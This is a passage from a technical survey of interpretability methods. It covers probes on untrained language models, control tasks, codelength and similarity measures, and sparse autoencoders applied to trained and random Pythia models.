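This kind of control takes much more computation than a model with random weights. Each of Sinha and colleagues' models took up to three days to pre-train on 64 graphics processors, while a random model needs no training.

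## What classifiers can read from untrained language models

Untrained models became a standard baseline after three studies of recurrent networks in 2018 and 2019. In all three, probes recovered grammatical properties from untrained networks. Researchers working on transformers later examined what such a probe uses and whether its score is a fair baseline.

### Tagging words with a random network

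Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which pre-training task a network learns the most grammar from. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the earlier input to keep, to predict the next word, translate English into German, predict a neighbouring sentence or reproduce the input sentence. Earlier comparisons had often used networks trained on different text, but Zhang and Bowman drew all their training text from the same news sources and kept the architecture nearly constant. This made an LSTM with random weights a natural addition to the comparison.

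They froze each network and trained a probe with one hidden layer on its internal states, using about 50,000 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. One task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The other was to give each word one of 1,327 "supertags" from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. In "she was running the office", the supertag of "running" shows that it takes an object on its right and a subject on its left.

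The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the best layer of each network. The simple rule in the third column ignores context and assigns each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

| Task | Share of labels used | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
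| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| CCG supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| CCG supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| CCG supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained LSTM was about 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. It beat every network trained to reproduce its input. With 1% of the labels, it fell below the simple rule on both tasks, while the language model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The apparent benefit of pre-training for part-of-speech tagging grew from 3 points to 15, although neither network had changed.

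An LSTM's architecture is also enough to make its first layer better for part-of-speech tagging than its second. Belinkov and colleagues found this difference in a translation model in 2017, which could suggest that translation teaches a network to process simple grammar first. Zhang and Bowman found almost the same gap with and without training. The first and second layers scored 95.8% and 92.9% in one of their translation models, and 93.7% and 90.5% in the untrained LSTM.

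### The memorisation account

Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe on an untrained network memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. "Run" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "to". In an untrained LSTM, the state at "run" contains a trace of the word before it, a random pattern that is the same each time that word appears there. Given enough labelled examples, the probe can learn which pattern goes with which tag.

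A probe on an untrained model needs many labeled examples because the model's word vectors are random, so learning to classify "wonderful" doesn't help the probe classify "superb". This lack of useful similarities matters most when there are few labeled examples.

The scores of individual layers fit this account. When trained on all the labels, probes on the LSTM's random word vectors, which contain no context, scored about the same as the simple rule, evidently because they had memorised the usual tag for each vector. With 1% of the labels, probes reached 79% accuracy on parts of speech from these word vectors but only 75% from the first layer. Mixing in the neighbouring words made the task harder, presumably because the same word then had a different vector in each context and the probe had too few examples to learn which differences mattered.

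To test the account more directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away from the current one, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes did better with the untrained network than with the trained one, which means that the untrained network's states contain the information a memorising probe would need. This result does not prove that the tagging probe used that information, but together with the sharp fall in accuracy when labels were scarce, it makes the account convincing.

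The trained networks scored higher on tagging than the untrained network, although their states reveal less about neighbouring words. If their scores depended on memorised neighbours, the trained networks should have done worse. Their states must therefore contain something more useful for tagging than the identity of nearby words.

### Sentence vectors without a trained encoder

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, asked similar questions about whole sentences. They built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, and used them to compare trained and untrained encoders. An encoder is a network that turns a sentence's word vectors into one vector, and all the encoders received the same pre-trained word vectors. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, for an LSTM encoder that reads the sentence in both directions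 and keeps the highest value in each dimension.

| Property | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
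| Main parts of the sentence | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |

Averaging the word vectors predicts tense as well as the untrained LSTM, which scores 89.2%. The word vectors already distinguish past from present forms, and in 95% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe can succeed without finding the main verb. The untrained LSTM most clearly beats averaging on swapped words, where it scores about 20 points higher.

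A low score doesn't show that information is missing. Conneau and colleagues also trained an LSTM to reproduce its input sentence from the sentence vector, which is hard to do without retaining the words. Yet a probe identified the right word from these vectors 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the untrained LSTM. They suggest that the trained network stores the words in a complicated form that the probe can't easily read. When an untrained model scores higher on such a task, its information may be easier to read rather than more complete.

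Conneau and colleagues got a puzzling result when they replaced a noun or verb in some sentences with another that fitted about equally well with the words next to it, then used a probe to identify the altered sentences. The probe was right 73.3% of the time with the untrained LSTM, against 54.2% with averaged word vectors, and training the LSTM hardly improved the score. They suspected some helpful bias in the architecture. But Wieting and Kiela later got 49.7%, or chance, from their random LSTM on the same task. A simple classifier based on word counts had scored 38.0%, which is too far below 50% to be bad luck on 10,000 test sentences. Some words may have signalled an altered sentence in the training data and an intact one in the test data. The untrained LSTM's high score could then come from a quirk of the dataset.

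### Three random encoders

Wieting and Kiela extended the idea by trying three designs to get the best sentence vectors they could from pre-trained word vectors without training an encoder.

A **random projection** multiplies each 300-number word vector e by a random matrix W with 4,096 rows, and then averages, sums or takes the maximum over the words:

h = pool(We₁, …, Weₙ).

The entries of W were drawn uniformly from between −1/√300 and 1/√300. The only other step, which is optional, sets negative values to zero.

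A **random LSTM** reads the sentence in both directions with random weights and pools its states. This is the architecture of InferSent before training.

An **echo state network** is a simpler recurrent network. At each word, it computes a candidate state from the current word and the previous state, and moves part of the way towards it:

cᵢ = f(Weᵢ + Uhᵢ₋₁ + b)

hᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ₋₁ + αcᵢ.

Here W, U and b are random, f is a fixed function, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. Designers usually scale U so that its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, which makes the influence of earlier words fade. Wieting and Kiela also ran this network in both directions and took the maximum over its states.

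A linear classifier then used the vectors for ten standard tasks, including sentiment, question type, paraphrase and similarity of meaning. On average, the best random encoders scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 above SkipThought. The gap to InferSent varied widely by task, from zero on separating subjective from objective sentences to 3.4 points on product reviews. These figures use the best of three random encoders for each task, which favours the random side slightly. The echo state network alone trails InferSent by 1.8 points. It did better than the other two random encoders, which Wieting and Kiela think is probably because it had more settings to tune.

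The comparison depends on matching the number of dimensions. A linear classifier has one weight per dimension for each class, so it has far more weights to fit with a vector of 4,096 numbers than with one of 300. Averaged 300-number word vectors trail InferSent by 4.7 points across the ten tasks. Randomly projecting them to InferSent's 4,096 dimensions reduces the gap to 2.7 points, and the best random encoders reduce it to 1.7. An untrained encoder can therefore close nearly two thirds of the gap between plain averaging and InferSent. With 24,576 dimensions, the echo state network classified 92.2% of questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for InferSent at its normal size and 90.6% for InferSent randomly projected to 24,576 dimensions.

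The word vectors were pre-trained, unlike those in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. The small gap therefore means only that training the encoder added little to the pre-trained vectors, not that pre-training in general adds little.

The choice of tasks also matters. On Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks, random projection was best at detecting which word a sentence contains, scoring 97.1%, compared with 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. The trained encoders had a clearer lead on tasks where word order matters. SkipThought identified the main parts of a sentence 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the best random encoder. In detecting whether two clauses joined by a conjunction had been swapped, SkipThought scored 68.9% and the best random encoder 63.1%. Knowledge of word order apparently helps very little on the ten standard tasks, so they understate what training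 an encoder can achieve.

### Word forms in 42 languages

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) examined the memorisation account in transformers. They probed mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two models pre-trained on about 100 languages, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, the probe predicts one grammatical feature of a particular word, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". Each task had 2,000 training examples, and no target word appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

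| Model | Always guessing the commonest class | Everything random | Random layers, trained token embeddings | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 41.0 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 41.0 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 91.8 |

The fully random models beat guessing by 26 and 29 points, although the probes had never seen the test words. This is probably because both models split words into smaller tokens, and the probes nearly always read the last token of the target word. In many languages, that token is an ending that marks case, number or tense. An ending such as "-ed" has the same random vector in every word, so a probe can memorise endings and apply them to new words. Using different words for training and testing does not prevent this.

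Acs and colleagues altered the sentences to test whether the models used context. Shuffling all the words except the target lowered pre-trained mBERT's score from 90.4% to 84.6%, and hiding two words on each side of the target lowered it to 86.0%. These changes shifted the random models' scores by less than one percentage point, so probes on those models evidently relied almost entirely on the target word.

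Random layers lost some of the information in the token embeddings. A probe on mBERT's trained token embeddings scored about 80%, but only 73.5% when random layers were added above them. *The Dead Salmons* found a similar loss for the coordinates of places. A trained model's token embeddings can be a harder baseline to beat than the same embeddings followed by random layers, so it makes sense to report both.

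### Is the untrained score a fair baseline?

Acs and colleagues concluded that they should not use random models as baselines. A probe on a random model may pick up only low-level patterns such as word identity, while a probe on a trained model may use more abstract information. This possible difference is another reason not to treat the untrained score as a share of the trained one, but it is a weaker reason to leave out the control, since a baseline should reveal low-level patterns. Without the control, a reader might credit pre-training with all 49 points between guessing (41.0%) and mBERT (90.4%). A probe on the random model can get more than half of that gain from consistent labels for word endings.

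Beating an untrained model may also be too easy a test. Acs and colleagues' main baseline was a small LSTM that read the sentence letter by letter and learned only from the 2,000 examples for each task. It averaged 85.0%, far more than either random transformer and only 5 points less than mBERT. The LSTM could learn useful features from the labels, whereas the random transformers' features were fixed. Comparing mBERT with the LSTM therefore tests whether pre-training helps someone who could train a small model for the task instead. A trained model may offer little over that alternative even if it beats its untrained copy by a wide margin.

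Acs and colleagues used random models to check another finding. They hid every combination of positions around the target word and calculated how much each position contributed to the probe's accuracy. In the pre-trained models, about 58% of the contribution from context came from the words before the target, and 42% from those after it. The random models had no such imbalance, which supports their view that the imbalance comes from the languages and not from the transformer architecture. The random models' reliance on word identity doesn't undermine this test, because it compares the contributions of different positions, not overall accuracy.

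### Untrained controls for larger models

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the step-0 checkpoint as a control for probes on Pythia. Probes on that checkpoint scored anywhere from chance to nearly perfect, depending on the task.

One task in He et al. uses prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the answer is "Jane". Each prompt has a counterpart in which Lisa waits and Jane gives the ring. Both contain the same words, so counting words can't separate them. Yet a probe on the untrained Pythia-6.9B was 92.8% accurate. The random network probably preserves enough of the word order for the probe to tell the giver from the receiver. He et al. therefore warn against attributing the probe's early success on this task entirely to learning. Without the score from before training, an accuracy of 92.8% early in training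 would have looked like evidence that the model had learned to track the two people's roles.

Word meaning, by contrast, became readable only with training. He and colleagues used classifiers to predict whether a token belonged to a category, such as animals, from the vector that Pythia-160M uses to score it as a possible next token. Across 35 categories, median accuracy rose from 49.9% before training, where chance is 50%, to 87.4% at the end.

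Some of the trained model's score still came from memorisation. Forms such as "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens, so one could be in the probe's training data and the other in its test data. When He and colleagues put all forms of a word in the same set, the final median fell to 84.1%. Accuracy on nouns for relations fell to chance, so the probe had succeeded on that category only by recognising other forms of words it had already seen. The untrained model could not have exposed this problem, because its random vectors for "dog" and "Dog" are unrelated.

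*The Dead Salmons* recommends contrasting such results with a task that a linear probe can't solve from the tokens alone. He and colleagues' simplest test of subject–verb agreement comes close. In prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", the probe has to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. The last noun is always singular, so it doesn't reveal the answer, and prompts with the same subject noun are either all in the training data or all in the test data. A probe given only the prompt's tokens remained near chance. A probe on Pythia-6.9B's final state was close to perfect by step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training.

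Ordinary sentences are much less well controlled. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also studies agreement in Pythia, but with about 1.58 million sentences from an existing corpus. Predicting the verb's number from only the last token before it is 84.7% accurate, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common form. An untrained network preserves that token well, so it could score highly on these sentences without identifying the subject. Its score on carefully balanced prompts would be much lower. An untrained network's score therefore depends on the test sentences as well as the model, and researchers can't carry it over from one dataset to another.

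Zhang and Bowman's finding that training can make words harder to recover also appears in large models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Accuracy on lemmas was higher at early checkpoints than at the end of training, and in Pythia it also fell in the later layers. Pythia's accuracy on inflections stayed high throughout. The paper suggests that the models retain less of a word's surface identity as training proceeds. If so, an untrained model could score higher than a fully trained one on lemmas, even though the trained model has learned far more about language.

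## Measures that separate learned structure from retained input

Probe accuracy depends on both whether an embedding contains a property and how easily a small classifier can find it. An untrained model can keep nearly all the information in its input, but in a form that a probe can use only with many labeled examples.

### The information objection

A natural way to define how much an embedding R contains about a label T is their mutual information,

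I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone sees the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, adopt this definition and show that it leaves a probe nothing to discover about the model. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a sentence can yield more information about its labels than the sentence already contains. If different sentences always get different embeddings, someone could in principle work back from the embeddings to the sentence, so the calculation loses nothing either. For any such encoder f and sentence S,

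I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S).

Training doesn't appear in this equation. By this measure, a trained BERT, an untrained BERT and the raw text are equally informative about grammar.

The condition is realistic for untrained models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for transformers that read from left to right. If the weights are drawn from any ordinary continuous distribution, two different inputs have zero probability of giving the last token the same vector, and gradient descent doesn't change this. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. Because the network is smooth, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always separates the two inputs. In billions of comparisons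 on six trained models, the researchers found no two inputs with the same vector. The theorem covers the last token's vector but not averages over tokens, which can lose information such as word order.

Pimentel and colleagues' own estimates show why the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. They trained the strongest probes they could to predict parts of speech in 11 languages, using either multilingual BERT or fastText, a set of pre-trained word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because BERT's embeddings also identify the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, including Turkish, where it was 4.2% lower. They attribute this to the limited training data.

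They also gave each word a fixed random vector. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with fastText and 0.72 bits with the random vectors. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they contain practically the same information, but only fastText gives similar words similar vectors.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. They choose a family V of permitted classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average cost, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, that any member of V can achieve. The usable information is

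I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T) is the lowest cost without the embedding. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase it. An encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted text, but a reader without the means to break the code can use only the latter.

In the earlier example of a square with diagonally opposite corners in the same class, a linear probe gets 0 bits from the two coordinates and the full 1 bit once an encoder adds their product. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this increase doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since the new feature only makes existing information more usable.

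This answers the objection, because pre-training can make a property easier to read even though it can't add information about that property. But random layers can also produce helpful features, so a gain over the raw input isn't enough to show learning. The result also depends on the choice of V. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing* that with very simple probes, one-hot encodings and random word vectors almost always beat BERT at identifying parts of speech and at labelling the grammatical link between two words. A very simple probe can use little besides the identity of the word, which those vectors encode most directly. A perfect probe would also eliminate BERT's advantage over an equally complete encoding of the sentence.

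They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the complexity of the probe and choosing harder tasks. When the task was to build a sentence's whole grammatical tree, contextual embeddings did much better than the others.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe could do by memorising. They assign a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and use it as the label wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

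On the first layer of ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. The difference between the two, called selectivity, was 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags (97.2%) but reached 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. Cutting the first probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

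Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the linear probe's results, in per cent.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer beats the untrained LSTM by only 0.3 points of accuracy but by 10.8 points of selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on this layer relies less on word identity, and so must use something that emerged in training. That is plausible, but 10.5 of the 10.8 points come from the lower score on random tags, which directly shows only that training made words harder to identify. Accuracy on the real tags did not also fall, which suggests that training made grammar easier to read, but the scores don't show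 this directly.

Selectivity needs an untrained baseline as much as accuracy does, because the untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Even if it does, the property may come from the input vectors and not from anything the layers learned.

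Pimentel and Valvoda's group also objects to control tasks, arguing that memorising words is part of knowing a language and that random tags remove ambiguity, so "love" can no longer be both a noun and a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. Under that assumption, the 74.48% its prompt-based probe scored on them would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The ELMo results support this doubt, because the same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on random tags depending on the representation. The control score therefore reflects the embeddings as well as the probe.

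A control task works best when it targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average ROC-AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other (guessing gives a score of 0.5). For pooled protein embeddings, the obvious shortcut is length, and a researcher could shuffle labels among proteins of about the same length.

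### Codelength

Zhang and Bowman showed the weakness of untrained embeddings by training the probe on fewer labels, and Hewitt and Liang limited memorisation by making the probe smaller. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine both ideas in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. If their shared probe gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits.

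Bob needs the probe too, and a probe that has memorised thousands of words would be expensive to send. The online code avoids sending it. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any model, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to send the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

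L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their embeddings),

where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ examples and the sum runs over all blocks after the first. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

Suppose there are 1,600 labels of two kinds, and that probes trained on two models' embeddings both eventually reach 97% accuracy, but the probe on the first model's embeddings learns faster. Suppose also that each probe's confidence always matches its accuracy. Encoding a label with a probe of accuracy a then takes −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits on average.

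| Labels sent | Fast: accuracy | Fast: bits | Slow: accuracy | Slow: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 95% | 57 | 80% | 144 |
| 401–800 | 96% | 97 | 90% | 188 |
| 801–1,600 | 97% | 156 | 97% | 156 |
| Total | | 457 | | 685 |

A comparison of final accuracy would call this a tie, but the slow learner needs 50% more bits.

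The variational code counts the cost of the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The more precisely a weight has to be specified, the more bits it takes. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's word embeddings, it kept 33 and 49 units for real parts of speech, but 214 and 137 for Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

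On those word embeddings, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The online code gave the opposite, more sensible order, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but codelength was not shorter for them in any.

Codelength also depends on arbitrary choices. The variational code depends on α, as Pimentel and colleagues note in *Pareto Probing*, and the online code depends on the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that a larger dataset can reverse the ranking of two representations. In a simplified version of their example, one representation is a copy of a binary label that is right 95% of the time, so each label takes about 0.29 bits. With the other,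 the probe can only guess until it has seen 100 labels, after which it predicts perfectly, for a total of 100 bits. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code with 200 labels (57 bits against 100) but the longer code with 1,000 (286 bits against 100). Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target level of error and counting the labels needed to reach it. Publishing the whole learning curve for both the trained and the untrained model would let readers do this for any target.

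### Trained and random ELMo

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy whose layer weights were random orthonormal matrices. The copy kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so the comparison covers only what the layers above them learned. The table shows accuracy in per cent and online codelength in kilobits for the first layer above the embeddings.

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Code, embeddings alone | Code, random | Code, trained |
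|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical link between two words | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference (whether two phrases mean the same thing) | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
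| Relation between two nouns | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

For parts of speech, the random model's accuracy is 2.1 points lower than the trained model's, and its code is 53% longer. The difference looks much larger in codelength, but it is also clear from the error rates, since the random model's 4.3% is nearly double the trained model's 2.2%. A stronger reason to use codelength is that it changes less with the design of the probe and its random seed.

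Voita and Titov draw some conclusions that their figures only partly support. They measure compression as the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely, divided by the actual code length. They write, for example, that for all tasks the random model's compression is closer to that of the embeddings alone than to the trained model's. Across seven tasks and two layers, this holds in 12 of the 14 comparisons under the online code, but in only seven under the variational code. For parts of speech at the first layer, the variational code gives a compression of 23.4 for the embeddings, 41.4 for the random model and 54.0 for the trained model, so the random model is closer to the trained one.

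Even the online result for parts of speech depends on the scale used to report it. The random model's compression of 38.5 is closer to the embeddings' 24.5 than to the trained model's 58.8, but when the same result is given in kilobits, the random model's 294 is closer to the trained model's 192 than to the embeddings' 462.

Coreference is the least clear case. At the second layer, the random model has the shorter variational code (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained model), but the trained model has the shorter online code (55 kilobits against 65). The random layers' online code is longer than the code for the embeddings alone, so mixing in context at random made this task harder to learn. Overall, the trained model has the shorter online code in all 14 comparisons and the shorter variational code in 13. The results are good evidence that the trained layers made most of these properties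 easier to read, but they don't establish what proportion of the improvement came from training.

### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, doesn't use a probe. For each pair of inputs, it calculates one similarity from their embeddings and another from an independent description, such as their pronunciation. The score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities. Rotating the embeddings changes neither the distances between them nor the score.

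Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, applied RSA and linear probes to three speech models, each in a trained and a random version. A transformer and a recurrent network had learned to transcribe speech, and a second recurrent network had learned to match spoken captions to images. The researchers looked for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, at two scales. The local tests used the network's state at a single moment, lasting a few milliseconds, and the phoneme spoken then. The global tests pooled the states over a whole utterance. The global probe predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, while global RSA compared the embeddings with the similarity of the phoneme strings a and b,

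1 − (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer string).

Both global methods clearly separated trained from random models, and in the recurrent networks the difference appeared from the early recurrent layers onwards. The local probe separated trained from random transformers well but showed only a small difference for the recurrent networks. Local RSA gave low scores throughout and hardly distinguished trained from random transformers. If Chrupała and colleagues had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that training barely affects how recurrent networks represent speech sounds.

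The paper attributes the local probe's results to the architecture. Each layer of a random recurrent network combines each moment with the one before, so deeper layers give a linear probe more useful features of the nearby sound. A random transformer mixes in the whole utterance from the first layer, so its deeper layers don't offer this benefit.

Local RSA probably suffers because it correlates embedding similarity with a variable that has only two values. Two moments either share a phoneme or don't, and most don't. Suppose 5% of pairs match, and their embeddings are on average one standard deviation more similar than those of other pairs. The correlation is then only about 0.21, while the same difference would give 0.45 if half of the pairs matched. Comparing strings for whole utterances avoids this problem because their similarity varies by degrees.

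For the global tests, Chrupała and colleagues suggest that averaging a random recurrent network's states over time brings them close to zero and leaves little information. This may not be the full explanation, because the cosine similarity used in RSA doesn't depend on vector length. The averages must also lose some of what distinguishes one utterance from another, or their small size must slow the probe's training. Plain averaging gave steadier results than a pooling method with trainable weights, which was harder to optimise.

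RSA can pick up an indirect relation. Captions with similar wording tend to describe similar images, so a network that had learned only about images could still score well on phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues checked for this with a regression that predicts phoneme similarity from image similarity. Adding the similarity of the embeddings reduced the error substantially in the top recurrent layers of the image-matching network. A researcher could replace the image similarities with the untrained model's similarities, then test whether adding the trained model's similarities improves the prediction.

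A low RSA score doesn't show that a property is missing. If embeddings vary equally in 768 directions and a property affects only one of them, that direction accounts for about 0.13% of the squared distance between two embeddings. A linear probe could easily detect the property even though it would barely affect the RSA score.

### Neighbours in the original space

The simplest score needs neither a probe nor a second set of similarities. Neighbour agreement is the share of embeddings whose nearest neighbour has the same label, or the average share among the nearest 5 or 10. If the labels are unrelated to the embeddings, the expected value is about

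Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the proportion of examples in class c. Two equal classes give 50%, but classes of 90% and 10% give 82%, so a raw figure means little without this baseline. Recalculating the score with shuffled labels shows how far it varies by chance.

The scores for the untrained and trained image networks in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (62% and 78%) come from their t-SNE maps. Either score could be higher or lower if calculated from the 16 numbers behind each point, because t-SNE can't preserve every neighbour relationship. Using those numbers is better because the score then doesn't depend on perplexity or on the map's starting positions.

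Neighbour agreement doesn't measure how much closer the neighbours are than other points, so it would miss the weakening of the two groups in the earlier t-SNE example. The silhouette score does measure this, but it assumes compact groups, so it can miss a pattern such as short proteins scattered around a core of long ones. Reporting both scores for the trained and the untrained model reduces the risk of missing either kind of effect.

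Both scores also need safeguards against easy matches, such as closely related proteins or tokens from the same sentence, which even an untrained model tends to place close together. Leaving these out tests whether the model also groups inputs that have less in common.

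## Sparse autoencoders on trained and untrained transformers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal vectors into a large number of features, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Unlike probes, control tasks and similarity analysis, this method does not require researchers to choose a property in advance. Many features from trained models look meaningful, but so do many from networks with random weights. Some tests clearly distinguish the features of trained networks from those of random ones, but others barely do.

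### Features and their descriptions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns from the vectors in one layer of a frozen language model. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list of feature activations,

z = σ(Wx + c),

where the function σ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

x ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b,

in which each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. Some designs penalise the sum of the activations. Others, called TopK, keep only the k largest. The list is longer than the vector because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It gives them overlapping directions, which causes little confusion if only a few are active at once.

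An autoencoder can have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers use a second language model to describe them. It reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. A model then receives this description with new passages. In "detection" scoring, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature is active on them. Both methods give a ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance. A high score means that the description predicts where the feature is active, but a feature for the single word "papers" can score as well as one for an abstract idea.

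### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder processed 100 million tokens of text, had 64 features for every dimension of the model's vectors and kept 32 active at a time. For each model size, they compared the trained model with its step-0 checkpoint, two norm-matched random models (one of which kept the trained token embeddings) and the control that draws new noise for every token. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder.

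For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The trained model outscored the random one more clearly at the smallest sizes, so the claim in the paper's title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fits the large models best.

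Heap et al. got similar results when they trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text, for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and when they varied the dictionary size, for Pythia-160M. They also trained a very small autoencoder on Pythia-1B, with two features per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the model's vectors much worse, yet the descriptions of its features scored about the same. The description score is therefore insensitive to both the quality of the autoencoder and the training of the language model. This result also casts some doubt on their suggestion that scores rise with model size because larger dictionaries have more specific features.

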